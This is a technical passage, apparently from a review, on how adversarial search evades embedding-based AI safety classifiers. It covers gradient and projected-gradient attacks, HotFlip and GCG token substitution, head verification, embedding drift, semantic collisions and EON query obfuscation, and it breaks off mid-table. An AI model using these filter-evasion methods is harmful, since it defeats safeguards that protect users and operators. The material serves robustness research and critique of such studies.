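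How to preserve the input's intended effect depends on the system. Biggio and colleagues attacked a detector that counted keywords in PDF files. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so they only let the search raise the keyword counts. Prompts have no such simple rule, so the attacker has to check whether the chatbot still answers the original request. The filter's gradient contains no information about that.

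### From the score back to the input

The encoder turns the input x into an embedding e, and the head turns e into the score g. The chain rule from calculus combines the two. To find how much one input number xᵢ affects the score, multiply its effect on each entry eⱼ of the embedding by that entry's effect on the score, and add up the results:

∂g/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂g/∂eⱼ) × (∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Suppose a tiny encoder computes e₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and e₂ = x₁², and the head computes g = 3e₁ − e₂. At x = (1, 1) the score is 8. The effect of x₁ is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1 and the effect of x₂ is 3 × 2 = 6, so the attacker should mainly lower x₂. Lowering x₂ by 0.1 brings the score to 7.4, exactly as predicted. Lowering x₁ by 0.1 instead brings it to 7.89 rather than the predicted 7.90, because the effect of x₁ depends on its current value. That effect is zero at x₁ = 1.5 and negative above that.

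A real encoder has many layers, and the same rule applies to each. Software works back from the score through the layers to the input, a calculation called a backward pass. One backward pass gives the effect of every input number on the score, and it takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the classifier.

The type of head determines how useful the gradient is. With a linear head, the gradient with respect to the embedding is the same everywhere. With a list of forbidden examples, the gradient depends on the closest example and changes abruptly when a different one becomes closest. The decision-tree heads that Ahmed and colleagues tested have no useful gradient, because their scores stay constant between sudden jumps. Biggio and colleagues expect that attackers could use other search rules against such classifiers.

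Because a linear classifier has a constant gradient, Biggio and colleagues' search against a linear PDF detector kept adding the highest-weighted keyword until it reached the maximum count, then moved on to the next. Between 5 and 10 additions were almost always enough to evade the detector at a threshold that blocked 0.5% of harmless files. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade, mostly because their scores were almost flat far from the boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped early.

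Some of this flatness can come from the formula that converts a raw score z into a probability p, so it doesn't show that a classifier is robust. The gradient of p is the gradient of z multiplied by p(1 − p), a factor of only about 0.00005 when z is 10. An attacker with full access can use the gradient of z instead. Carlini and Wagner tried one attack formula with probabilities and with raw scores on a classifier of handwritten digits, using randomly chosen wrong digits as targets. It succeeded on 44% to 74% of images with probabilities, depending on how they kept the pixel values valid, and on all of them with raw scores.

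### One step, then three

Each iteration of the search starts by computing the gradient at the current input. The attacker takes a small step that lowers the score, moves the result back to the nearest permitted point if it has left the permitted region, and runs the classifier again to measure the new score. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, study this method, projected gradient descent, on images. In the notation used here, one iteration is

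xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇g(xₜ)) )

where ∇g is the gradient, α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves a point to the nearest permitted one. Taking the sign moves every pixel by the same amount, as in the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

For example, the toy filter in the first section had a forbidden example at (3, 4), a request at (4, 3) and a threshold of 0.9. Rescaled to length 1, the forbidden example is w = (0.6, 0.8) and the request is x = (0.8, 0.6), so the request scores w · x = 0.96. Suppose the attacker can set the embedding directly and wants to keep its similarity to the original at 0.98 or higher. Each iteration subtracts 0.2w from the embedding and rescales the result to length 1.

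| Stage | Embedding | Score | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.800, 0.600) | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| After step 1 | (0.840, 0.543) | 0.938 | 0.998 |
| After step 2 | (0.883, 0.470) | 0.906 | 0.988 |
| Step 3, before projection | (0.926, 0.377) | 0.857 | 0.967 |
| Step 3, after projection | (0.903, 0.429) | 0.885 | 0.980 |

The third step takes the embedding's similarity to the original below the floor of 0.98, so projection turns the embedding back until the similarity is exactly 0.98. This raises the score from 0.857 to 0.885, which is still below the threshold of 0.9, so the filter allows the input.

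The steps have the same length, but each lowers the score more than the one before. At the start, the embedding and w point in nearly the same direction, so subtracting w mostly shortens the embedding, and rescaling cancels the shortening. About 28% of the first step turns the embedding, and this share grows with the angle between the embedding and w.

With a deep encoder, the attacker has to recompute the gradient after every step because its direction changes as the input changes. Mądry and colleagues found that the larger a successful change to an image was, the less its direction matched the gradient at the original image, and some changes pointed partly against that gradient. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were very similar. They therefore conjecture that other attacks using only gradients won't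 do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, so it may not extend to text.

A short search that fails is weak evidence that the classifier is robust. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong attack may need thousands of iterations to estimate a classifier's robustness accurately.

### Penalties, and goals that conflict

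Projection enforces a limit after every step. The alternative is to add a penalty to the quantity that the attacker minimises, so that breaking the limit becomes costly without being impossible. In the toy example, the attacker could minimise

g(x′) + λ (1 − sim(x′, x))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the best embedding for three values of λ.

| λ | Score | Similarity to the original | Result |
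|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.854 | 0.966 | Filter allows it, but it breaks the floor |
| 2.5 | 0.894 | 0.984 | Meets both conditions |
| 3 | 0.913 | 0.991 | Filter still blocks it |

The attacker has to search for a suitable penalty strength, because a weak penalty lets the input drift too far from the original and a strong one leaves it blocked. Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the classifier's term instead. With a small weight the attack rarely succeeded, and with a large one it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. They got the best results from the smallest weight that still succeeded.

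Penalties are more flexible than projection, which requires a way to find the nearest permitted point. That is easy when the limit is a maximum change per pixel. For more complicated limits, projection is itself an optimisation problem, as *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning* (2019) points out. A related method adjusts the penalty weights during the search but guarantees the limits only in the long run. For text, there is no known formula for finding the nearest sentence with the same meaning, so an attacker has to use a rough substitute, such as a list of synonyms.

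Both methods can get stuck when the goals conflict. Once a search that uses projection reaches the edge of the permitted region, it moves along the edge and stops when the gradient is perpendicular to it (*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, 2023). In the two-dimensional toy example, the edge is a single point, so the search can't move along it. If the attacker raised the floor to 0.99, the lowest possible score would be 0.91 and the filter would block every permitted input. The filter would also block every permitted input if the request worked only while the embedding's second number was at least 0.5, because the score couldn't fall below 0.92.

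A search with a penalty stops where the gradients of the two terms cancel, even if the classifier still blocks the input, as it does with λ = 3. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports a stall of this kind when the penalty depended on disagreement with a second classifier.

Biggio and colleagues added a term to the search objective that drew malicious files towards regions where harmless files are common. This raised the attack's success rate against neural networks, because the extra term gave the search a direction to follow where the classifier's own gradient was almost zero. It lowered the success rate against a linear detector, because the route to the boundary was less direct.

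### From pixels to tokens

For images, the attacker can mostly ignore that pixel values are whole numbers. Carlini and Wagner searched as if the values were continuous and rounded them at the end. When rounding weakened an attack, they repaired it by changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed. They could make Inception v3, a large image classifier, give wrong answers by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which shifts its value by one level out of 256.

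Tokens can't change gradually like pixels, but an attacker can still compute a gradient for them. A language model has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and it looks up the vector for each token in the text. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that this lookup gives the same result as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient, so the attacker can compute it with respect to every entry of the one-hot vector, including the zeros.

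For each position in the text, the search takes the gradient with respect to the current token's vector and computes its dot product with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is the dot product for b minus the dot product for a. One backward pass is therefore enough for all 600,000 estimates in the toy search.

### HotFlip and GCG

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used these estimates to attack a classifier that reads text character by character and sorts news articles into four topics. Their method ranks every possible character swap after one forward and one backward pass, applies a promising one, and computes a new gradient for the changed text. A beam search keeps several partly edited versions, so an early mistake doesn't ruin the attack. The method changed 4.2% of characters on average. It succeeded on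 more than 90% of the articles, even when success required the classifier to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. Human readers chose the right topic 87.5% of the time for the original articles and 85.7% for the altered ones, so most of the meaning survived.

Whole words were much harder to replace. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested word replacements on a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. They required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the old one's, and they excluded common function words. Under these rules, they created only 41 successful examples with one or two replacements, 2% of the reviews the classifier had judged correctly. The difference between the two experiments is partly due to their different classifiers, but it also suggests how much a strict rule about meaning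 can restrict a search.

This kind of estimate can be badly wrong. For example, suppose a token with vector v = (v₁, v₂) contributes v₁ + v₂² to the harm score. The current token is at (1, 1), so it contributes 2, and the gradient there is (1, 2).

| Replacement | Vector | Estimated change in score | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.7) | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| B | (1.0, −1.2) | −4.40 | +0.44 |
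| C | (0.0, 0.9) | −1.20 | −1.19 |

Although the estimate ranks B far ahead of the others, choosing B would raise the score. The gradient at (1, 1) correctly shows that lowering v₂ a little reduces the score, but not that the effect reverses once v₂ is negative. An attacker who computes the true score for all three candidates will choose C.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, which uses this correction. GCG was designed to make chatbots comply with requests they would otherwise refuse, but it can also lower a safety classifier's score. In each round, it uses the gradient to make a shortlist of replacements for every position the attacker may edit. It then draws a random sample from these lists, computes the true loss for each sampled replacement, and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

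An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also tested its candidates, but it chose one position in advance in each round. GCG considers candidates at all positions, which made it much more successful. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the chatbot Vicuna produce 100 specified strings, GCG succeeded on 88% and AutoPrompt on 25%.

GCG uses the true loss to decide which replacement to keep, so the gradient only has to be accurate enough to produce a good shortlist. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one, which avoids the backward pass and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

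### Where the estimate fails

Token B illustrates the most basic failure. A first-order estimate treats the score as a straight line, which is accurate only near the starting point, and another token's vector may be far away. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make language models malfunction, criticises GCG for overlooking this. Its own search considers only tokens whose vectors are close to the current token's, which makes the estimates more reliable but can miss a good replacement further away.

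Replacements can also interfere with each other. For example, changing either "delete" or "records" might make a request look harmless, while changing both might produce a phrase that the encoder places near another forbidden example. Adding the estimated effects of the two changes would miss this. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) therefore uses the gradient only to choose which words to replace, then tests combinations of replacements together. It doesn't use gradients to reword whole sentences, because a reworded sentence usually has a different number of words, so the gradient computed for the original fifth word may not apply to the new fifth word.

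The tokens a search chooses may also change when they are written as text. If a search chooses the two tokens "un" and "der", the text becomes "under", which the model will probably read as a single token with a different vector. The attacker therefore has to convert the result to text, split it into tokens again and recompute the score. Different models also split the same text differently. In Leong's measurements, random sequences of 20 tokens for the encoder DeBERTa became about 35 tokens on average for Llama Guard, so swapping one DeBERTa token can change several Llama Guard tokens.

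### Embeddings, token vectors and real text

A gradient attack can change the final embedding, the token vectors that enter the encoder, or the text itself. Users can enter only text, so a successful attack on the embedding or the token vectors isn't by itself a bypass.

The three-step example above changed the final embedding, so it tested the head but not the encoder. Such an attack may succeed only at embeddings that no text produces, as the last section explained, so its failure can be more informative than its success. If an exact calculation shows that every embedding with a similarity of at least 0.99 to the original is on the blocked side, the filter must also block every text whose embedding is that close. This calculation is easy for a linear head. For a complicated head, a failed gradient search doesn't prove that all these embeddings are blocked, because the search may have stopped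 too early.

When the attacker changes the token vectors, the test includes the encoder. The attacker can adjust these vectors almost continuously, like pixels, but most of the resulting vectors belong to no token. In the example with tokens A, B and C, moving the vector to (0, 0) would reduce its contribution to the score to 0. The nearest token is C, which contributes 0.81, so converting the vector into a token loses most of the improvement from A's 1.29. The results of Zou and colleagues are consistent with this difficulty. PEZ and GBDA, two earlier methods that search continuously instead of choosing among tokens, produced none of the specified strings.

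Results on token vectors can also mislead a developer who wants a stronger classifier. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added worst-case noise to the character vectors while training their news classifier, HotFlip's success rate fell from 98% to 87%. When they trained on real altered texts instead, it fell to 69%. Training on vector noise therefore protected the classifier less than training on changes that an attacker could type.

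In an attack on real text, each candidate must consist of actual characters and pass through the same tokenizer and encoder as any other message. Biggio and colleagues suggest changing the real object at every iteration, so that it follows the path of the continuous search as closely as possible, instead of looking for a matching object at the end. HotFlip and GCG similarly make one actual replacement at a time. Leong used GCG to move 47 of 100 prompts across a safety classifier's threshold.

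## Tests made directly on embeddings

A researcher can test a classifier head on embeddings alone, without building an attack text. Two studies from 2026 do this. One draws boxes around the embeddings of harmful texts and calculates the lowest score inside them. The other perturbs embeddings to simulate a model update and measures how well the head still works. Both report severe failures, but the results are less damaging than they first appear.

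### The lowest score in a box

Red-teaming, in which people try to break a system, can show that particular attacks fail but not that no attack exists. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) sought a mathematical guarantee by formally verifying only the classifier's head, leaving out the encoder. Formal verification can prove that a classifier gives the right answer for every input in some region, but it is hard to apply to text. Approximation errors build up across the layers of a deep transformer until the bounds are too loose to be useful. Text also has no obvious equivalent of the regions used for images, such as all pictures that differ from a given one by at most one grey level.

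Their head is the logistic one from the first section, whose probability of harm rises with z = w · x + b. The lowest probability in any region is therefore at the point with the lowest z. In a box, each entry xᵢ of the embedding lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ, and the lowest z is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The formula works because each entry adds a separate term to z. That term is smallest at the entry's lower limit if its weight is positive, and at its upper limit if its weight is negative. Setting every entry this way gives the corner of the box where z is lowest. If the head blocks that corner, it blocks every embedding in the box. The calculation takes about as much work as scoring a single text.

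For example, suppose the weights are (2, 1), b is −1 and the filter blocks at a probability of 0.5, which corresponds to z = 0. Two harmful texts have embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The smallest upright box around them runs from 0.2 to 0.9 in the first dimension and from 0.1 to 0.8 in the second. Both weights are positive, so the box's lowest-scoring corner is (0.2, 0.1).

| Point | z | Probability of harm | Decision |
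|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text at (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.71 | Blocked |
| Harmful text at (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.55 | Blocked |
| Corner at (0.2, 0.1) | −0.5 | 0.38 | Allowed |

The head classifies both texts correctly, but it would allow some points inside the box. Whether a box contains such points depends on how it is drawn. The two texts lie on a diagonal line, and a box with sides parallel to that line is just the segment between them. Along this segment, z falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.2 and stays above 0, so the tilted box passes the test.

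Kezins and colleagues also rotate their boxes so that the sides align with the directions in which the embeddings vary most. They find these directions using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method. Rotating the weights in the same way leaves every score unchanged, so the result is still exact.

### Ten thousand toxic texts

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They then built the boxes from 10,000 harmful exchanges in ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of implicit hate speech. They measured ordinary performance on 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen texts, and used the same 200 texts to choose the main threshold for each classifier that best balanced catching harmful texts against blocking harmless ones. The false positive rates below are calculated from their accuracy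 and recall figures.

| Classifier | AUC | Main threshold | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.956 | 0.48 | 86% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 0.37 | 85% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 0.80 | 100% | 3% |

They tried to verify one large box per classifier, then sets of smaller boxes around dense clusters of embeddings, and every configuration failed. Verification still failed after they lowered the thresholds for BERT and GPT-2 until both classifiers caught all 100 harmful test texts. The paper reports one result per set of smaller boxes, so a failure means that at least one box in the set contained a hole.

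### Why the boxes failed

A box around the embeddings of 10,000 texts is mostly empty. In 768 dimensions, the usual size for BERT, it has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners. A rough estimate of how far the worst corner lies from any text assumes that the coordinates along the sides of the box vary independently, follow normal distributions and affect the score equally. Among 10,000 texts, the most extreme value of each coordinate lies about 3.9 standard deviations from its average. The worst corner combines the most damaging extremes of all 768 coordinates, so its z lies about 3.9 × √768, or more than 100, standard deviations below that of the average harmful text. If only 20 coordinates affected the score, the figure would still be about 17. Almost any classifier, however good, would fail such a test.

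The convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that contains the texts' embeddings, avoids the box's empty corners. It consists of the embeddings and all their weighted averages. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe the hull as the ideal shape for such tests, but say that computing it in many dimensions takes too much computation, which is why researchers use boxes. With a linear head, though, nobody needs to compute the hull. The z of a weighted average is the weighted average of the z values, so no point in the hull can have a lower z than the lowest-scoring text. Running the classifier on the 10,000 texts therefore gives the exact minimum for the hull. The box test can add only the corners outside the hull, where there may be no texts.

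Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the texts to find out what had caused the holes. Some of the harmful texts themselves scored far below the thresholds, with lowest scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. These low scores are enough to explain why the large boxes failed, since each contains all 10,000 texts, including those that the classifier allows. They may not explain failures among the smaller boxes, because the clustering algorithm can leave outlying texts out of every cluster, and the paper doesn't report whether the lowest-scoring texts were in one.

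They take the low scores as confirmation that the holes correspond to real adversarial misclassifications. The misclassifications are real, but nobody altered these texts to fool a classifier, so these are ordinary misses of the kind already expected from BERT's 86% recall. Some may also come from the mismatch between the training and test data. In the two published examples, the user's prompt lists stereotypes about women or Chinese people, and the chatbot's reply is largely irrelevant. A classifier trained on AEGIS may have seen few exchanges like these.

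The boxes were also a poor description of harm. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 of the harmful texts and tested whether they contained the other 100. The large box for Llama contained only 23% of these texts, compared with 83% for GPT-2. They conclude that the larger model spreads harmful texts over a much wider area. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of dimensions. A new text from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of having the highest or lowest value in any one direction, and a single such value puts it outside the box. If the directions were independent, about 86% of new texts would land inside GPT-2's 768-dimensional box and about 44% inside Llama's 4,096-dimensional one. GPT-2's result is close to this estimate. Llama's is lower, so there may also be some real spreading, or the sides of the box may fit the original texts too closely.

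The boxes also contained harmless texts. Kezins and colleagues report a precision of 56% for the large GPT-2 box. They define precision as the share of harmless texts that fall outside the box, so the other 44% fell inside it. A GPT-2 classifier that passed the test would have to block that 44%, so an operator shouldn't want it to pass.

### Coverage as a probability

The second kind of test in the study replaces the box with a Gaussian mixture, which describes the harmful embeddings as one or more bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud c has a weight πc, a centre μc and a covariance matrix Σc, which records how widely the entries vary and how they vary together. A linear head turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve of z values, with mean mc = w · μc + b and variance sc² = wᵀΣcw. The coverage is the share of these curves above the threshold τ:

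coverage = Σc πc [ 1 − Φ( (ln(τ/(1−τ)) − mc) / sc ) ]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the logarithm converts the threshold from a probability to a value of z. For example, with one cloud whose z values have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 0.5 converts to z = 0 and gives 84% coverage. Raising the threshold to 0.8, or z = 1.39, reduces coverage to 35%.

Kezins and colleagues report these results:

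| Classifier | Harmful test texts caught, main threshold | Coverage, main threshold | Coverage, lowered threshold | Harmless texts blocked, lowered threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 80% | 80% (same threshold) | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

With the lowered threshold, the BERT filter would reach 100% coverage but would also block 59 of the 100 harmless texts. The GPT-2 filter would block 83 of them to reach 98% coverage.

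BERT's coverage at the main threshold was 55%. The study used a single cloud for BERT, so the formula depends only on the mean and variance of z over the 10,000 texts. This coverage puts the threshold just 0.13 standard deviations below the average harmful text. If the bell curve is a fair description, BERT blocks many harmful texts by a small margin, and an attacker would need to move those texts' embeddings only slightly.

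But BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful test texts, which would be extremely unlikely if the true share were 55%. Either the z values don't follow a bell curve, or the 100 test texts were easier than the 10,000. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by counting how many of the 10,000 texts scored above the threshold, which doesn't require assuming a bell curve.

The figure for Llama depends on a cruder approximation. Estimating a full covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions takes far more than 10,000 texts, so Kezins and colleagues ignored how the entries vary together, and they concede that this may underestimate the spread. For example, if two entries each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the true variance of z is 3.8, but the approximation gives 2. If the average harmful text is 2 above the threshold, the calculated coverage is 92%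 and the true coverage is 85%. If the correlation is negative instead, the approximation overestimates the variance and underestimates the coverage.

The paper calls these percentages probabilistic certificates, but their accuracy depends on how well the curves fit the data. They also apply only to harmful texts drawn at random from the fitted distribution. An attacker looks for texts that the classifier misses, so even a correct coverage of 98% wouldn't mean that 98% of attacks fail.

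### Heads that stay fixed while embeddings change

Companies often replace a language model with a newer version. A head trained on the old model's embeddings may then receive the new model's embeddings, which it was never trained on. Sahoo and colleagues tested how much change such a head can tolerate. They took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a collection of public comments from news sites. They embedded these with two Qwen language models, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion. They trained a logistic head on 7,000 comments, used 1,000 to choose settings, and tested the head on the remaining 2,000.

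The researchers then perturbed the test embeddings in three ways while leaving the head unchanged. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every entry, a fixed shift adds the same vector to every embedding, and a rotation turns every embedding by the same random rotation matrix. A single number, σ, sets the size of each perturbation. After perturbing the embeddings, they rescaled each one to length 1.

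With σ below 0.01, AUC fell by less than 5%. At σ = 0.028, AUC was 0.4975, which is chance level, and accuracy was 51.7%. Larger disturbances left AUC near chance. All three kinds of disturbance gave similar results.

The head's average confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its predicted class, nevertheless fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Sahoo and colleagues report that 72% of its mistakes came with a confidence above 0.8, so an operator who watched only the average confidence could miss the failure. This could happen with any logistic head, because confidence depends on the size of z and not on whether its sign is right. For example, a toxic comment with z = 3 gets a 95% probability of being toxic, but if a disturbance lowers z by 6, the comment gets a 95% probability of being harmless.

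The paper's confidence figures aren't fully consistent. Accuracy was 51.7%, so 48.3% of predictions were wrong, and confident mistakes reportedly made up 38.4% of all predictions. Confident mistakes would then be 79% of all mistakes, not the reported 72%. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rises from 1.2% to 22.6% in the text but from 6.1% to 26.9% in a figure. The size of the disturbance affects the main conclusion, but these inconsistencies don't.

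### How large the disturbances were

According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, the disturbances turn an embedding by very different angles. Gaussian noise turns it by about arctan(σ√896), or 31 degrees at σ = 0.02, as mentioned earlier. The paper's figure of 1 degree fits only the fixed shift, whose total length is σ. The rotation turns the embedding by σ × 90 degrees.

| σ | Gaussian noise | Fixed shift | Rotation |
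|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.02 | 31° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.028 | 40° | 1.6° | 2.5° |
| 0.15 | 77° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

Sahoo and colleagues take the similar results for the three disturbances as a sign that the fragility is fundamental. But the Gaussian noise turned the embeddings about 17 times as far as the rotation and 27 times as far as the shift. If disturbances of such different sizes really had the same effect, that would also need explaining.

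The fixed shift should hardly affect AUC, but it can ruin a deployed filter. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.5 from each score leaves their order, and so the AUC, unchanged. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block three of the four texts before the shift and none afterwards. Rescaling the shifted embeddings changes the order slightly because their lengths differ, though typically by less than 0.1% at σ = 0.02.

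The sudden drop under Gaussian noise is also hard to explain. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same spread, and AUC starts at 0.85, then noise changes it to

AUC = Φ( 1.04 / √(1 + r²) )

where r is the spread of the noise in the score divided by the spread within each class. A 5% fall, to 0.81, requires r = 0.65. Doubling σ doubles r to 1.3, which gives an AUC of 0.74. Even at σ = 0.028, AUC should still be about 0.69. Reaching 0.51 would require r to be about 41. A head that loses less than 5% at σ = 0.01 therefore shouldn't be at chance at 0.02 or 0.028, whatever its weights are. Scores that don't follow bell curves would change these figures, but probably not by enough to produce a drop that sudden.

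The appendix attributes the result to a low signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared score divided by the variance of the noise. It gives a ratio of 2.79 at σ = 0.02 and states that classification falls to chance below about 3. But if the scores are normally distributed, a ratio of that size implies an AUC of about 0.80, and chance is 0.5. The reported value of σ also does not match the appendix, which describes σ rising in equal steps from 0 to a maximum of 0.10 or 0.15, over six or eight levels. The first level with noise would then be 0.014, 0.020, 0.021 or 0.030, but the results give it as 0.028.

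Sahoo and colleagues claim that a 1-degree rotation can make a safety classifier perform no better than chance, but this doesn't follow from the procedure they describe. They also didn't measure a real model update. They list the size of real changes between model versions as unknown, and warn that the disturbances they tested may not resemble those changes. These problems don't prove that classifier heads keep working after an update.

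The study also concludes that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. With the instruction-tuned model, 18.7% of comments lay closer to the centre of the wrong class, compared with 12.3% for the base model. But one model has almost seven times as many parameters as the other, so the difference could be due to size rather than tuning.

### What happens in real updates

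*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests transfer more directly, by applying heads to a model's actual successors. The study trains a linear head to detect harmful prompts from the internal vectors of each of four base models. It then applies each head, unchanged, to two successors, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The study found that the heads transferred even though the vectors had rotated. Sahoo and colleagues tried to imitate this kind of update, but the real updates did not cause a general collapse in the heads' performance.

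Whether a head still works on another version of a model may depend on which vector it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested heads that identify who wrote a text, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot. Heads that read the vectors at the words of the text worked almost as well on the other version of the model. Heads that read the last position, where the model forms its answer, transferred only partially, and in one case hardly at all. The study tested for authorship rather than harm, but a company that updates a model has reason to retest any safety head that reads the last position.

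Further training can destroy a safety classifier. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* fine-tuned three guard models, LlamaGuard, WildGuard and Granite Guardian, on harmless data to specialise them. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and all its outputs became ambiguous. The study attributes this to the loss of the boundary between harmful and harmless texts inside the model. This training changed the guard itself, whereas Sahoo and colleagues kept the head fixed and changed the embeddings it received.

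### From an embedding back to a text

An attacker can exploit a region of embedding space that the classifier head misclassifies only if some text has an embedding there. Kezins and colleagues couldn't convert any of the regions they found into a prompt. They consider this impossible in principle, because a single vector compresses the whole text. *NLP Verification* calls the general problem the "embedding gap", and Casadio and colleagues note that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

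Related evidence comes from steering, a technique that changes a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) searched for prompts that would produce the same activations without steering, using an exhaustive search over tokens and long prompts filled with examples, and concluded that none exist. The study tested only small models, and its task was harder than an attacker's, because an attacker can use any text that scores below the threshold and keeps its harmful effect, rather than having to match a particular vector. The region below a flat boundary is vast, and many points in it may be easy to reach even if the worst corner of a box is unreachable.

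Casadio and colleagues found that smaller regions around a text's embedding were easier to verify but contained fewer new sentences. They improved on both measures by drawing each box around a sentence and several rewordings of it. Such a box better reflects the changes an attacker might make than one around 10,000 unrelated texts, but it can still include sentences with a different meaning. For example, when they asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one of its rewordings was a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation.

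A head that withstands random disturbances may still fail against an attacker who follows the gradient. For a linear head, any successful edit to the text must turn its embedding by at least the smallest angle that reaches the boundary, which was 2.9 degrees in the earlier example. But this guarantee excludes almost no edits if replacing one word typically turns an embedding by 10 degrees. Finding out how far edits turn embeddings requires changing actual texts and measuring the result.

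## Texts that share an embedding but not a meaning

Two texts with unrelated meanings can have similar embeddings. *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) showed how to write such texts on purpose. It defines a semantic collision as a text that is unrelated to a given text but that a model judges equivalent to it. Unlike the usual adversarial example, a collision changes the meaning while keeping the model's output the same, so it exploits the invariance errors described earlier.

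### Semantic collisions

Song and colleagues assume full access to the model and search with gradients. The search first gives every word in the vocabulary a probability at each position in the text, such as 70% for "boat" and 30% for "ship". The model's input at each position is the average of the word vectors, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities can change gradually, so the attacker can follow the gradient. A beam search then replaces them with actual words, and the two stages alternate until the similarity stops rising. Taking the most likely word at each position works less well because it discards the probabilities of the other candidates.

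The attacked models date from 2020 or earlier. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, a paraphrase detector gave an average confidence of 97% that a collision meant the same as the target question. Inserting collisions into irrelevant documents moved their median search rank from 1,000 to about 10. A system that suggests replies in a conversation ranked the collision first 99% of the time, and a summariser always ranked it as the most relevant sentence. The attack works both on models that compare two embeddings and on models that process the two texts together, so not all of these results depend on cosine similarity.

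Most of these collisions were gibberish, which a perplexity filter can catch. (Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.) Song and colleagues therefore added a second goal to the search and maximised

(1 − β) · similarity + β · log-probability of the text

where β sets how much fluency counts. The more fluent collisions still came first among the suggested replies 86% of the time. Another version exploited a weakness of language models, which tend to find repeated common words unsurprising. It filled part of the text with such words, which made the collisions even less readable but helped them pass the filter.

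Collisions are most directly useful against filters that admit only approved topics. The Hokkaido researchers added random export-control terms to off-topic queries. A collision search could instead choose the most effective words, and the off-topic question would remain in the text for the chatbot to answer.

### Noise that retrieves the right item

*Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2026) applies the idea to systems in which a safety classifier decides whether to admit a query, and a retriever then embeds the query and fetches the document, tool or image with the closest embedding. The attacker replaces the query with a meaningless string, here called a proxy, that has nearly the same embedding. The embedding model under attack is the retriever, and the safety classifiers are separate models that take the query text as input.

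The main search, which uses no gradients, starts with a string of punctuation marks. It tries replacing one short fragment at a time and keeps a replacement only if it raises the string's cosine similarity to the original query. For images, it starts with a white picture and changes one colour value at a time. The search has no access to the items in the collection, their ranking or the safety classifier's decisions. Gupta and colleagues fixed each proxy before testing it.

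They first tested ordinary queries. The retriever had to match each request to one of many intents (CLINC150), choose a software tool (BFCL) or find a scientific document (SciFact). The table shows how often the original query and its substitute had the same top result with the encoder BGE-base.

| Task | Main search | Gradient-based search | Main search, fragments shuffled | Random fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
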